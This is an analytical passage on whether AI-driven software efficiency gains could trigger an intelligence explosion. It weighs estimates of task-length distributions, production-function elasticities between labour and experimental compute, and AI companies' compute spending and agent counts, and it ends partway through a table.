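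Tadepalli estimates k from 96 of METR's tasks that people have completed under timed conditions, using only the tasks above a cut-off. The table shows how much the estimate changes with the cut-off, though it should change little if the tail is truly Pareto. The last column gives the capability returns recalculated for each estimate, with his other central inputs unchanged.

| Cut-off | Tasks above it | k | Remaining work automated by each doubling of the horizon | Capability returns |
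|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 40% | 1.9 |
| 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 60% | 3.45 |

The estimate of k more than doubles, so a single Pareto curve doesn't fit the tasks over this range. Long tasks become rare faster than such a curve predicts, but that may only reflect which tasks METR has timed. The sample has no task longer than 18.5 hours. METR estimates that 31 tasks in its full set take eight hours or more, but only five of those have measured times. Research projects can last months, and including them would probably give a lower k.

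METR's study of open-source developers has a similar problem. The value of k rises from 0.86 with a one-hour cut-off to 1.87 with a four-hour cut-off, but METR had asked the developers to submit tasks that would take no more than two hours.

The capability condition holds at all three cut-offs when the other inputs stay at their central values, and fails only if k is below about 0.38. But when k is 0.52, the capability returns are only slightly higher than the efficiency returns, so it is much less clear that efficiency is the bottleneck. If σ is also 0, the capability returns fall to about 0.5. The simulation includes values of k as low as 0.52 but none lower.

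METR's tasks have a clear goal and automatic scoring, and need little knowledge of the surrounding project. Whatever cut-off is used, an AI that can do an eight-hour task of this kind may still fail at a two-hour task with a vague goal, such as deciding which of five disappointing results deserves another experiment.

### More, faster or better workers

A company can also use freed compute to run its AI workers faster instead of running more of them. Suppose its 1,000 workers now need half as much compute each. Running 2,000 of them would speed up research by 41% if λ is 0.5. Running the same 1,000 at double speed would double the pace, apart from any wait for experiments, because faster workers don't duplicate more of each other's work.

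Doubling workers' speed usually takes more chips than doubling their number, though. Dean's thousand hypothetical chips could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Choosing the faster workers reduces total output about 15-fold. But if λ is 0.5, they would still get more research done, because making each copy 30 times as fast speeds up research 30-fold, while having 440 times as many copies speeds it up only 21-fold. With a λ above about 0.56, the larger workforce would get more done.

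The company could also let each worker think for twice as long about every problem. This helps most with tasks that AI can almost do, since longer thinking may turn a failure into a success and reduce the share of work that only humans can do. Longer thinking also has diminishing returns. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, agents reached a plateau both when they ran for longer and when more of them ran in parallel.

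The company could instead use the freed compute to train a better model. In the opening example, halving the compute each worker needs freed 20 units. Adding those to the 40 units used for training gives the company 1.5 times as much training compute. Davidson and Houlden's estimates imply that doubling training compute raises the work a model does per unit of inference compute by about 1.5 doublings. At that rate, the company's 1,000 workers would do the work of 1,840 of the old ones. The evidence Davidson and Houlden cite gives a range of 1,630 to 2,250. If the company had run more copies instead, it would have 2,000 workers.

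These totals are too close to settle the choice, but the better model has other advantages. A thousand better workers duplicate less of each other's work than 2,000 ordinary ones, and they may be able to do tasks that no number of ordinary ones could. The company can also switch the 20 units back to running workers when training ends. But it has to wait for the training run, while extra copies can start at once.

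A larger efficiency gain would probably go into a mixture of more, faster and more capable AI workers. In *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay published by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that once AI matches top human researchers, each tenfold rise in effective compute might provide 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in professional rank, such as going from the 1,000th-best software engineer to the 50th-best.

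Six such steps make up the million-fold rise considered earlier, in which 1,000 times as many copies think four times as fast. The six steps also improve the copies' rank by a factor of nearly 100 million. In Greenblatt's example, a company starts with 20,000 copies that think 50 times as fast as people and are about as good as the tenth-best AI researcher in the world. It ends with 20 million copies that think 200 times as fast as people and are each far better than any human.

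If λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many copies contribute only a factor of 32, so with the fourfold speed, the total increase in the pace of research is about 126-fold instead of 4,000-fold. Any further increase has to come from the copies being more capable, which is the hardest part to estimate. Greenblatt's evidence includes exams such as the LSAT, on which GPT-4, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5, scored about one standard deviation higher. Exam scores are weak evidence of how good an AI far beyond the best humans would be at research, and he calls the post more speculative than his usual work.

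Greenblatt gives two reasons for not using the whole gain to make AI workers cleverer. Some work benefits more from extra workers than from cleverer ones, and a company in a hurry needs short training runs, which favour smaller and faster models.

### A practitioner's objection

In *Lossy self-improvement*, published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is already speeding up AI research but doubts that this will lead to an explosion. He expects friction and repetition to reduce the gains from each round of improvement, so that progress will look closer to linear than exponential in hindsight.

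One of Lambert's reasons is that a company can't usefully direct 10,000 AI workers at one problem. The models are so similar that they keep proposing the same solutions, and someone has to give them things to do. Lambert thinks a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents and that some people can make good use of 30 or 40, but that few could come up with 300 or 400 tasks a day. He expects AI managers to have the same difficulty soon.

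He illustrates the limit with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about work that only partly divides. If a fraction q of a project can be shared among n workers, the project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − q) + q/n)

With q at 95%, a hundred workers finish about 17 times as fast as one, and a thousand finish just under 20 times as fast. No number of workers can be more than 20 times as fast. This limit is stricter than a λ of 0.5, with which a thousand workers would be 32 times as fast as one and adding more would increase the speed further.

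But the law applies to a single project with a fixed amount of work, and a company can run many projects at once. It also limits only the gains from adding workers. Doubling the workers' speed shortens the steps that must happen in sequence as well as those that can happen in parallel. Lambert's argument is therefore a good reason to spend freed compute on faster or better workers, but a weaker reason to expect it to achieve little.

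His doubts about AI agents' ability are harder to answer. Agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's prediction error, but a model with a lower error isn't always more useful to people. He thinks the best researchers get many ideas to work together and balance many measures at once. He estimates that over 90% of the difficulty in refining a trained model lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance. He also remembers the excitement during his PhD about *AutoML*, software that automatically searches for better model designs, but AutoML never changed how he did his job.

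In Tadepalli's terms, Lambert expects the human-only share of research to stop shrinking while it still includes the most important judgments. That would contradict the high estimate of capability returns, but the data behind the estimate can't rule it out, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scores, and Lambert expects AI to keep improving on such tasks.

He also mentions company politics, since people will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of compute, but he doesn't expect this to slow research much. He expects the final bottleneck to be the intuition of the best few researchers and the time it takes to run experiments.

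## Whether a fixed supply of experiments cancels the gain

AI workers need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If a company uses the freed compute only to run twice as many workers, they all share the same supply of experiments. Workers who were already waiting for test results then wait twice as long, and the next efficiency gain comes hardly any sooner.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calls the limited supply of experiments the best objection to a software intelligence explosion. People who expect an explosion can concede that AI workers will one day get as much as possible out of every experiment, and still hope that progress stays fast afterward. Skeptics answer that ideas get harder to find, so each further gain takes more experiments, and a company that can't run more will slow down.

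Some circumstantial evidence suggests that experiments matter. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* reports that, among several areas of software, AI has had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI admits that this can't show whether more researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. Tadepalli's two conditions for an explosion leave out experiments, but Tadepalli grants that experiments could be a strong complement to research labour.

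### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists describe how inputs combine with a *production function*. The one in this debate has a constant elasticity of substitution, and with equal weights on its two inputs it is

F = [½E<sup>ρ</sup> + ½L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here F is the pace of software progress, E is experimental compute and L is research labour. Each is measured relative to its starting level, so all three begin at 1. The parameter ρ (unrelated to the correlation between agents above) reflects how well compute and labour can replace each other, and σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

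Suppose E stays at 1 while L grows without limit. If ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero and F approaches 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup>. At ρ = −1, no number of AI workers can more than double the pace. At ρ = 0, the function becomes the square root of E × L, so F also grows without limit.

| ρ | σ | Pace with twice the labour | With 1,000 times | With 100,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
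| −1 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.5 | about 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 316 | none |

At ρ = −0.2, doubling the initial number of workers speeds up research by 40%. With 1,000 times as many workers, research is about ten times as fast, and doubling the workforce again adds only 14%. The first doubling speeds up research by about as much at ρ = −0.2 as at ρ = 0, so a company that has just begun to add AI workers would learn little about its ceiling from its early results.

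The equal weights are Davidson's simplification. If experimental compute had two-thirds of the weight, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would be about 8 instead of 32.

### Evidence from factories

Epoch AI had earlier concluded that a software-driven explosion was about as likely as not if researchers' effort is the only input. It now considers that assumption "most likely incorrect". Since nobody had a good estimate of σ for AI research, Epoch AI looked at estimates from other parts of the economy. In 2014, Oberfield and Raval estimated an elasticity of about 0.7 between labour and capital in US manufacturing. Epoch AI argues that a similar value for AI research would stop an explosion before software became even ten times as efficient.

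An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which implies a ceiling of about six times today's pace. Davidson has heard that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times today's pace.

Epoch AI also observed in early 2025 that software libraries and coding tools had already automated much of the programming in research without any dramatic acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, report that AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them, so the earlier observation is now a weaker guide.

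Davidson thinks evidence from factories is a poor guide to AI research. Economists typically estimate ρ from cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas a company with improving software could run thousands of times as many AI workers on the same chips. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter or faster. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the top employee instead of the median one.

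Estimates over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Chad Jones has suggested that a business can't do much with many new workers at once until it invents production methods that suit them. Davidson expects fast-thinking AIs to invent such methods in days or weeks instead of years. They could rewrite a company's research plans that quickly, but would still have to wait for the results of new experiments.

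One of his main reasons for expecting a higher ρ is that he thinks the ceilings from manufacturing are too low. He finds it implausible that trillions of maximally intelligent researchers would speed up today's software progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they would speed it up less than 30-fold. With the same chips, he says, they could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, optimise every part of the software and have much better ideas. He concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

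This argument bases ρ on a guess about the ceiling, so it is only as reliable as that guess. Davidson talked to AI researchers about the ceiling, but he allows that a skeptic could accept a low one. He also says that where ρ falls between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference in the early stages of an explosion. That seems to understate the effect, because 1,000 times as much labour makes research 32 times as fast if ρ is 0 but only ten times as fast if it is −0.2.

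His most important reply is that there are several ways to improve AI, and a company can choose whichever one depends least on experiments. It might build better software around an existing model, for example, or have the model produce better training data. A shortage of compute stops progress only if it blocks every way to improve AI.

The production function treats both inputs alike, so it also limits the gain from adding chips. At ρ = −0.4, a fixed staff with unlimited chips could work at most about six times as fast. AI companies have increased their compute much faster than their staff for years and still want more, which is hard to reconcile with such a low ceiling and so favours Davidson. A skeptic could assume instead that extra chips always help while extra labour doesn't, but the factory estimates wouldn't support that function, because economists fitted a different one to the factories.

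### When experiments get cheaper too

Davidson's other main reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. When training efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If the same improvement also doubles the number of AI workers, then both E and L in the production function double. This exactly doubles F, whatever ρ is, so the ceiling rises as the software improves.

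Forethought's report on the software intelligence explosion says better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient.

But this reply holds only to the extent that the same improvements reduce the compute needed for both workers and experiments. Rounding a finished model's parameters to 4 bits frees compute for more workers, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed for a test that trains a new model from scratch. Suppose the company can run only 1.4 times as many experiments each time its workforce doubles. After ten doublings, it has about 1,000 times as many workers and 32 times as many experiments. At ρ = −0.4, research is then about 100 times as fast, compared with 4.9 times with a fixed number of experiments. Even a partial reduction in the compute experiments need therefore makes the estimate from manufacturing much less restrictive.

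### Experiments near the frontier

Skeptics reply that a company wants to know what will work in its next big training run, not what works on models of a fixed ability. It therefore needs *near-frontier experiments*, which are test runs that are a substantial fraction of the size of the largest training runs at the time. Davidson gives the example of a test that uses 1% of a company's compute.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express the number of such experiments as

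n = x · E / T

with E now in the same units as training compute, T. The factor x reflects how far researchers can scale an experiment down. If a test a thousandth the size of the main run tells them what they need to know, x is 1,000.

In the company with 100 units of compute, E is 20 and T is 40, so an x of 1,000 allows 500 useful experiments. Doubling training efficiency leaves that number unchanged, because the main run also produces a better model and the tests must improve as much to remain useful. The company can run more useful experiments only if it gets more chips, shrinks the main run or raises x.

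The company could avoid this problem by keeping its best model at the same level of ability and only reducing the compute needed to run it. Its experiments would then need less compute too. But the estimates of r given earlier suggest that a loop that only multiplies copies of the same AI would probably fade. The capability improvements that might keep the loop going also make the experiments more demanding.

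Davidson replies that if near-frontier experiments were a true bottleneck, algorithmic progress would have slowed down, and it hasn't. Over the past ten years the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than before.

This is good evidence against a strict limit, but weaker evidence that scarcer experiments do no harm. The comparison uses the whole world's compute, but a leading company could have kept running as many experiments as before by increasing its spending on training and experiments together. Some of the measured progress also came from using known designs, such as the transformer, in ever larger training runs, which requires no new experiments.

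He also expects researchers to learn from smaller and smaller tests, which would raise x in the formula. Whitfill and Wu point out that a constant x makes no difference to whether an explosion happens. AI workers would therefore have to be better than people at extrapolating from small tests, and keep getting better. For the supply of experiments to keep up with a workforce that grows 1,000-fold, x would have to rise from 1,000 to a million.

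It is hard to tell how far this could go. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, finds that the algorithmic improvements that help most at scale also take the most compute to find and validate. But Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small training runs.

The retraining experiments described earlier give some support to both views. The transformer beat the LSTM even in the smallest runs, so a tiny test would have picked the right design. It would have badly understated the transformer's advantage in larger runs, though tests at two sizes could have shown the trend. A small test would miss an idea that helps only in large runs.

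### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of AI companies themselves. They use the growth equation from earlier, with F(E, L) in place of research effort, and suppose that an AI can fully replace human researchers while the company's chips stay fixed. They define an explosion as explosive growth in the quality of algorithms. Whether it can happen depends on σ:

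| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | r > 1 |
| σ equal to 1 | (1 − γ) · r > 1, where γ is the weight of compute in research |
| σ below 1 | Ideas become easier to find as software improves (β < 0) |

If σ is below 1, fixed experimental compute caps research effort, so growth can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find. If they did, human researchers could set off an explosion without any AI workers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

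To estimate σ, they look at how companies responded as compute became cheaper relative to staff. A company that minimises its costs should follow

ln(E/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

where H is the number of staff, w is their pay and p is the price of compute. Suppose compute becomes half as expensive relative to pay. With a σ of 0.5, the company will use 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and with a σ of 2 it will use four times as much. If σ is above 1, cheaper compute leads the company to spend a larger share of its budget on compute.

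The data cover 27 company-years from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. With total research compute as the input, the estimate of σ is 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. With near-frontier experiments as the input, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

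The same spending leads to opposite conclusions because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If compute becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training runs grow 100-fold, an experiment that uses the same fraction of the largest run's compute costs ten times as much. Companies shifted their spending from staff to compute. If they were buying compute, they bought more of it as it became cheaper, as expected if compute and staff can replace each other. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they spent a growing share on them even as the price rose, which suggests that staff couldn't replace those experiments.

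Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different data and methods:

| Variant | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local wages to correct for other influences on pay | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

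They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which by their own conditions makes an explosion implausible rather than plausible. The difference may matter less in practice, because 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.12, which is within Davidson's range. With equal weights, that puts the ceiling at about 300 times the starting pace, and AI progress could become much faster long before it came near that limit.

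The data are weak, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The headcounts include product and operations staff, some of the pay figures come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and they had to guess which chips each company used. The weakest part is research compute, which they didn't measure. The Information, a news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu applied this ratio to every company in every year.

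The assumption fixes E/T at one third, so the number of near-frontier experiments changes in their data only when x does. They warn that the estimate for such experiments could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps explain why that equation fits the data so closely.

The version with total research compute has somewhat better data. But if it were correct, allowing for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, yet σ fell from 2.58 to about 0. Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. Chan and colleagues take the result to mean that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

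### Improvements that accumulate

A production function gives the pace of research at one moment, for given numbers of workers and experiments. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how those numbers change as improvements accumulate, so an estimate of σ alone is not enough to tell.

Let a be the number of times the supply of useful experiments doubles for each doubling of AI workers, and suppose it is at most 1. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually sets the pace, so research effort grows only as fast as the supply of experiments. The loop then keeps accelerating if

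a · r > 1

If every improvement cuts the compute needed per worker and per useful experiment by the same factor, as in Davidson's reply, a is 1 and the condition is r > 1, even if σ is very low. If only near-frontier experiments are useful and x stays the same, a is 0 and the loop fades however high r is. With a at 0.5, r has to be above 2. Factory data can't help estimate a, because hiring more factory workers doesn't make the machines cheaper.

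Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right production function. The function depends on how much extra intelligence helps research and on how AI differs from human researchers, and we understand both poorly. They would rather directly measure how much research speeds up when AI becomes more capable, which may be possible without knowing the function.

### Allowing for compute in the returns to research

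If σ is 1 and the number of experiments stays the same, each doubling of labour raises research effort by only 1 − γ doublings, so r is multiplied by 1 − γ. In the earlier estimate, γ is about two-thirds, roughly the share of research money that AI companies spend on compute instead of staff. This cuts r to about a third of its value. Chan and colleagues cite Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates of r for three areas of AI, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. Dividing these by three gives a range of about 0.4 to 0.6.

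Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates to calculate how quickly algorithmic efficiency would improve after AI takes over all of AI research, if compute were no obstacle. The first doubling would take 4.5 months and each later one 76% as long as the one before, so nine doublings would take about 17 months. If labour contributed only a third as much, each doubling would take 46% longer than the one before, and nine doublings would take more than 23 years.

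Estimates of r based on headcount also leave out the growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest counting compute as part of research effort. They divide the growth rate of efficiency by the average growth rate of all research inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. Since late 2022, OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency has improved perhaps threefold a year. With two-thirds of the weight on compute, these figures give an r of about 0.95. If compute is then held fixed, r falls to about 0.3.

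If efficiency improved tenfold each year, which is Ho's best guess, the two figures would rise to about 2 and 0.7. The figure with compute held fixed would exceed 1 only if efficiency improved more than 30-fold a year.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes a much smaller allowance for fixed experimental compute, lowering r only from 4 to 3. If it instead divided r by three and kept its other adjustments, its final estimate of r would fall from 1.2 to about 0.5.

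The threefold cut is rough. Spending reflects each input's contribution only if companies can buy as much of both as they want at the market price. A company that can't find enough good researchers will spend less on them than their contribution justifies. The cut also assumes that experiments never get cheaper. If a is 0.5, r falls by only a third, and its range drops from 1.2–1.9 to 0.8–1.3, with the threshold of 1 near the middle.

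If σ is below 1, the cut to r grows with the workforce, because each extra worker adds less. At ρ = −0.4 with equal weights, half of r counts at the start, but only a third counts once there are 5.7 times as many workers. A loop with an r of 3 would then stop accelerating. This result is similar to Epoch AI's claim that an explosion would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold, though Davidson couldn't tell how Epoch AI arrived at that claim. At ρ = −0.2, the same loop would keep accelerating until there were 32 times as many workers.

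Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware, despite compute bottlenecks. Epoch AI thinks an explosion driven by software alone is unlikely by default, but Davidson says he isn't sure that they really disagree.

### Experiments that could narrow the range

The forum post mentioned earlier proposes giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. In August 2025, Whitfill and Wu wrote that they planned randomized trials to estimate σ. Both also co-wrote Cunningham's September 2026 paper, which reports no results from such a trial. Chan and colleagues wrote that same month that settling the question will take more data.

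The compute budgets in such a trial would have to differ a lot. Doubling the labour raises the pace by 38% at ρ = −0.4 and by 41% at ρ = 0, and nobody could detect a gap that small between teams of people. A hundredfold cut in compute would be more informative. In the equal-weights model, a team with a hundredth of its usual budget would work at 10% of its usual pace if ρ is 0, at 6% if ρ is −0.2 and at 4% if ρ is −0.4. Cutting a team's compute is also far cheaper than hiring a hundred times as many researchers. The teams would need time to adapt, though, since people used to plenty of compute may take months to find methods that suit a small budget.

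Companies could provide some of the missing evidence without running experiments, by publishing how they divide research spending between people, data, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI workers, as Cunningham and colleagues ask. These figures would replace the guess of two-thirds, and several years of them would replace Whitfill and Wu's fixed ratio. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to report this.

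To learn how far they can scale experiments down, researchers have to check whether improvements found in small training runs also work in large ones. The comparison of the transformer with the LSTM tested this, but only far below frontier scale. Checking its extrapolation directly would take a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

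## What limits the number of AI workers in practice

More efficient algorithms put more AI workers on the same chips only if companies want more workers and lack the chips to run them. If so, we should see companies rationing access to their models, rents for AI chips rising, customers wanting more AI work than companies can supply, and each batch of new chips soon filling up with workers.

Usage limits are weak evidence by themselves. A subscriber on a fixed monthly fee who sends twice as many requests costs the company more without paying more, so the company has a reason to cap heavy use even when it has spare chips. Rents are stronger evidence, because a chip normally gets cheaper to rent as better ones come out. The fourth sign would be the strongest evidence, because it shows what a company does when it gets more chips.

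### Signs of a shortage

The most detailed evidence comes from the prospectus that Anthropic, which develops Claude, published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic writes that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand exceeds that capacity, it rents more at short notice, usually at a higher price.

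A company about to sell shares has a motive to describe demand as strong, but Anthropic's finances support the claim. According to prospectus figures quoted in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, the company had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. That is nearly 15 times what it spent on compute in the first half of the year. Much of the money will go to chips ordered for later years, but a lack of cash clearly did not keep Anthropic from running more copies of Claude.

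The hourly price of renting an AI chip also rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Anthropic agreed to rent all of one data centre and part of another from xAI, a competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Higher manufacturing costs may explain some of the increase. Epoch AI reports that memory now makes up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

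*Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI, estimates the world's capacity to run AI models and finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The fourth sign is less clear. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times as high as a year earlier, while its spending on compute to serve customers was only 2.3 times as high. Each dollar of that compute therefore brought in about six times as much revenue. More efficient models explain part of this, but Anthropic also points to buying capacity well in advance. Many of the paying customers arrived after the chips did, which suggests that Anthropic had more spare capacity in early 2025 than the word "consistently" implies.

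Anthropic's revenue rose by about 150% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 45% in the third. Thezvi attributes the slowdown to customers' dislike of several versions of Claude and to OpenAI's impressive competing model. But growth would also have slowed if Anthropic had filled its spare capacity and had to wait for new chips, and the revenue figures don't show which happened.

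Some chips can't run any workers because they aren't connected yet. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. Power is one cause of delay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its authority to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres. The orders show that regulators see a problem, but they don't establish how much compute is delayed.

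Better chips can partly make up for a shortage of electricity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while their computing power grew about 17-fold, so OpenAI got about 1.8 times as much computing power from each watt. If its electricity supply had stayed the same, replacing old chips with new ones would have less than doubled its computing power in those two years.

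### How companies divide their compute

Anthropic can be short of chips for its customers and still have plenty for its AI researchers, because it decides how to share them out.

| Company and period | Serving customers | R&D and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Less than half | More than half |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44%, plus up to 5% for free users | At least 51% |
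| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27%, plus up to 7% for free users | At least 66% |

Epoch AI worked out the OpenAI shares from press reports, and Tom's Hardware estimated the Anthropic shares from the prospectus. OpenAI shifted its compute spending towards customers in 2025, while Anthropic shifted towards R&D and internal use, where its compute spending grew about fivefold in a year, twice as fast as its compute spending for customers.

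In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments*, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's total compute spending with the estimated cost of training the models it released. OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute that year, and only about 10% of it went to the final training runs of released models, according to a 2026 follow-up by Epoch AI. The rest paid for tests at different scales, basic research, synthetic training data and other development work, so "experiments" is a loose label. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

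These figures also matter for the argument about near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu assumed that companies spend a third as much on research compute as on training. If training means only the final runs of released models, OpenAI spent nine times as much on everything else as on training, a ratio 27 times the one Whitfill and Wu assumed. Most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of training and research. Estimating how scarce near-frontier experiments are therefore requires knowing what a company counts as an experiment.

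None of these breakdowns shows how much compute goes to running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues need that share for their model, but their entry for it is "No data available". Dean's forecast keeps it at 5 to 10% of a leading company's compute, with 35% going to experiments and 20% to generating training data.

Anthropic also reported that about 6% of its AI research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July 2026. For research that AI itself carried out, the share was 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

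### Thirty thousand agents

Anthropic has also given a public count of its AI workers, and no other leading company appears to have published a comparable one. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. The count excludes agents on other platforms.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, including those who do no research, so it was running nearly six agents per employee. If the agents run day and night, they work about as many hours as 126,000 people with 40-hour weeks. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* forecast that each leading company's effective workforce would grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two.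 Counting each agent as one worker, Anthropic reached tens of thousands in six months.

An agent can't necessarily replace an employee, though. It may spend much of its time waiting for a test to finish or for a person to answer a question. Anthropic's monitoring system checked over a billion agent decisions in August. If they all came from these 30,000 agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds. That is a busy pace, but we can't tell from it how useful the decisions were.

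We would need to know how much compute each agent uses to tell whether chips limit the number of agents. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used about 1.2 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. If each agent kept one H100 equivalent busy, 30,000 agents would take up 2.5% of that stock, and Anthropic could double the number of agents without taking much compute from other uses.

A project at Anthropic suggests a much higher figure. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. That is $22.50 an hour per agent, presumably including the experiments they ran. At that rate, running 30,000 agents for half a year would cost about $3 billion, a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026. Doubling the number of agents would then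 mean large cuts to training or to the service customers get.

Public data don't show where the true share lies between 2.5% and a third. METR studied Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and saw no bottleneck that would stop AI progress from accelerating further. But according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks before publication, so outsiders can't check it.

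### What the next chip is worth

A company should use each extra unit of compute where it is worth most. In the earlier example, a company with 100 units freed 20 of them by halving the compute its AI researchers needed. Suppose one more unit is now worth $5 million a year for experiments, $3 million for serving customers and $2 million for running more AI researchers. The first freed units should go to experiments. As the company completes its most promising experiments, the value of using another unit for them falls, and once it reaches $3 million, the remaining units should go to serving customers. The company would then run no more AI researchers than before, although the freed compute could have doubled their number.

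Anthropic's accounts suggest how much an extra AI researcher has to be worth. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for customers and earned $16.3 billion from it, or nearly $7 for each dollar. The next dollar would probably have earned less than the average, and partners such as cloud companies take part of the revenue. Still, Anthropic put two-thirds of its compute into R&D and internal use while it had customers it couldn't fully serve, so it must expect that compute to be worth a great deal later.

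So compute was scarce at Anthropic, but we can't conclude from this that its research needed more agents. A manager who gets more chips for research can also use them for experiments, a larger training run or synthetic data. The choice depends on how well the existing people and agents can use each of these.

When an efficiency gain halves the compute needed to run a model, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers or do twice as much paid work for customers. If the price of that work stays about the same, serving customers becomes more attractive, as does running researchers.

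### Cheaper work and higher spending

When something gets cheaper to use, people use more of it, which cancels some or all of the saving. Economists call this a *rebound effect*. Suppose an AI company halves both the compute each task needs and the price it charges per task, and the number of tasks customers buy is proportional to price<sup>−ε</sup>, where ε measures how strongly customers respond to price.

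| ε | Tasks customers buy | Compute the company needs for them |
|---|---|---|
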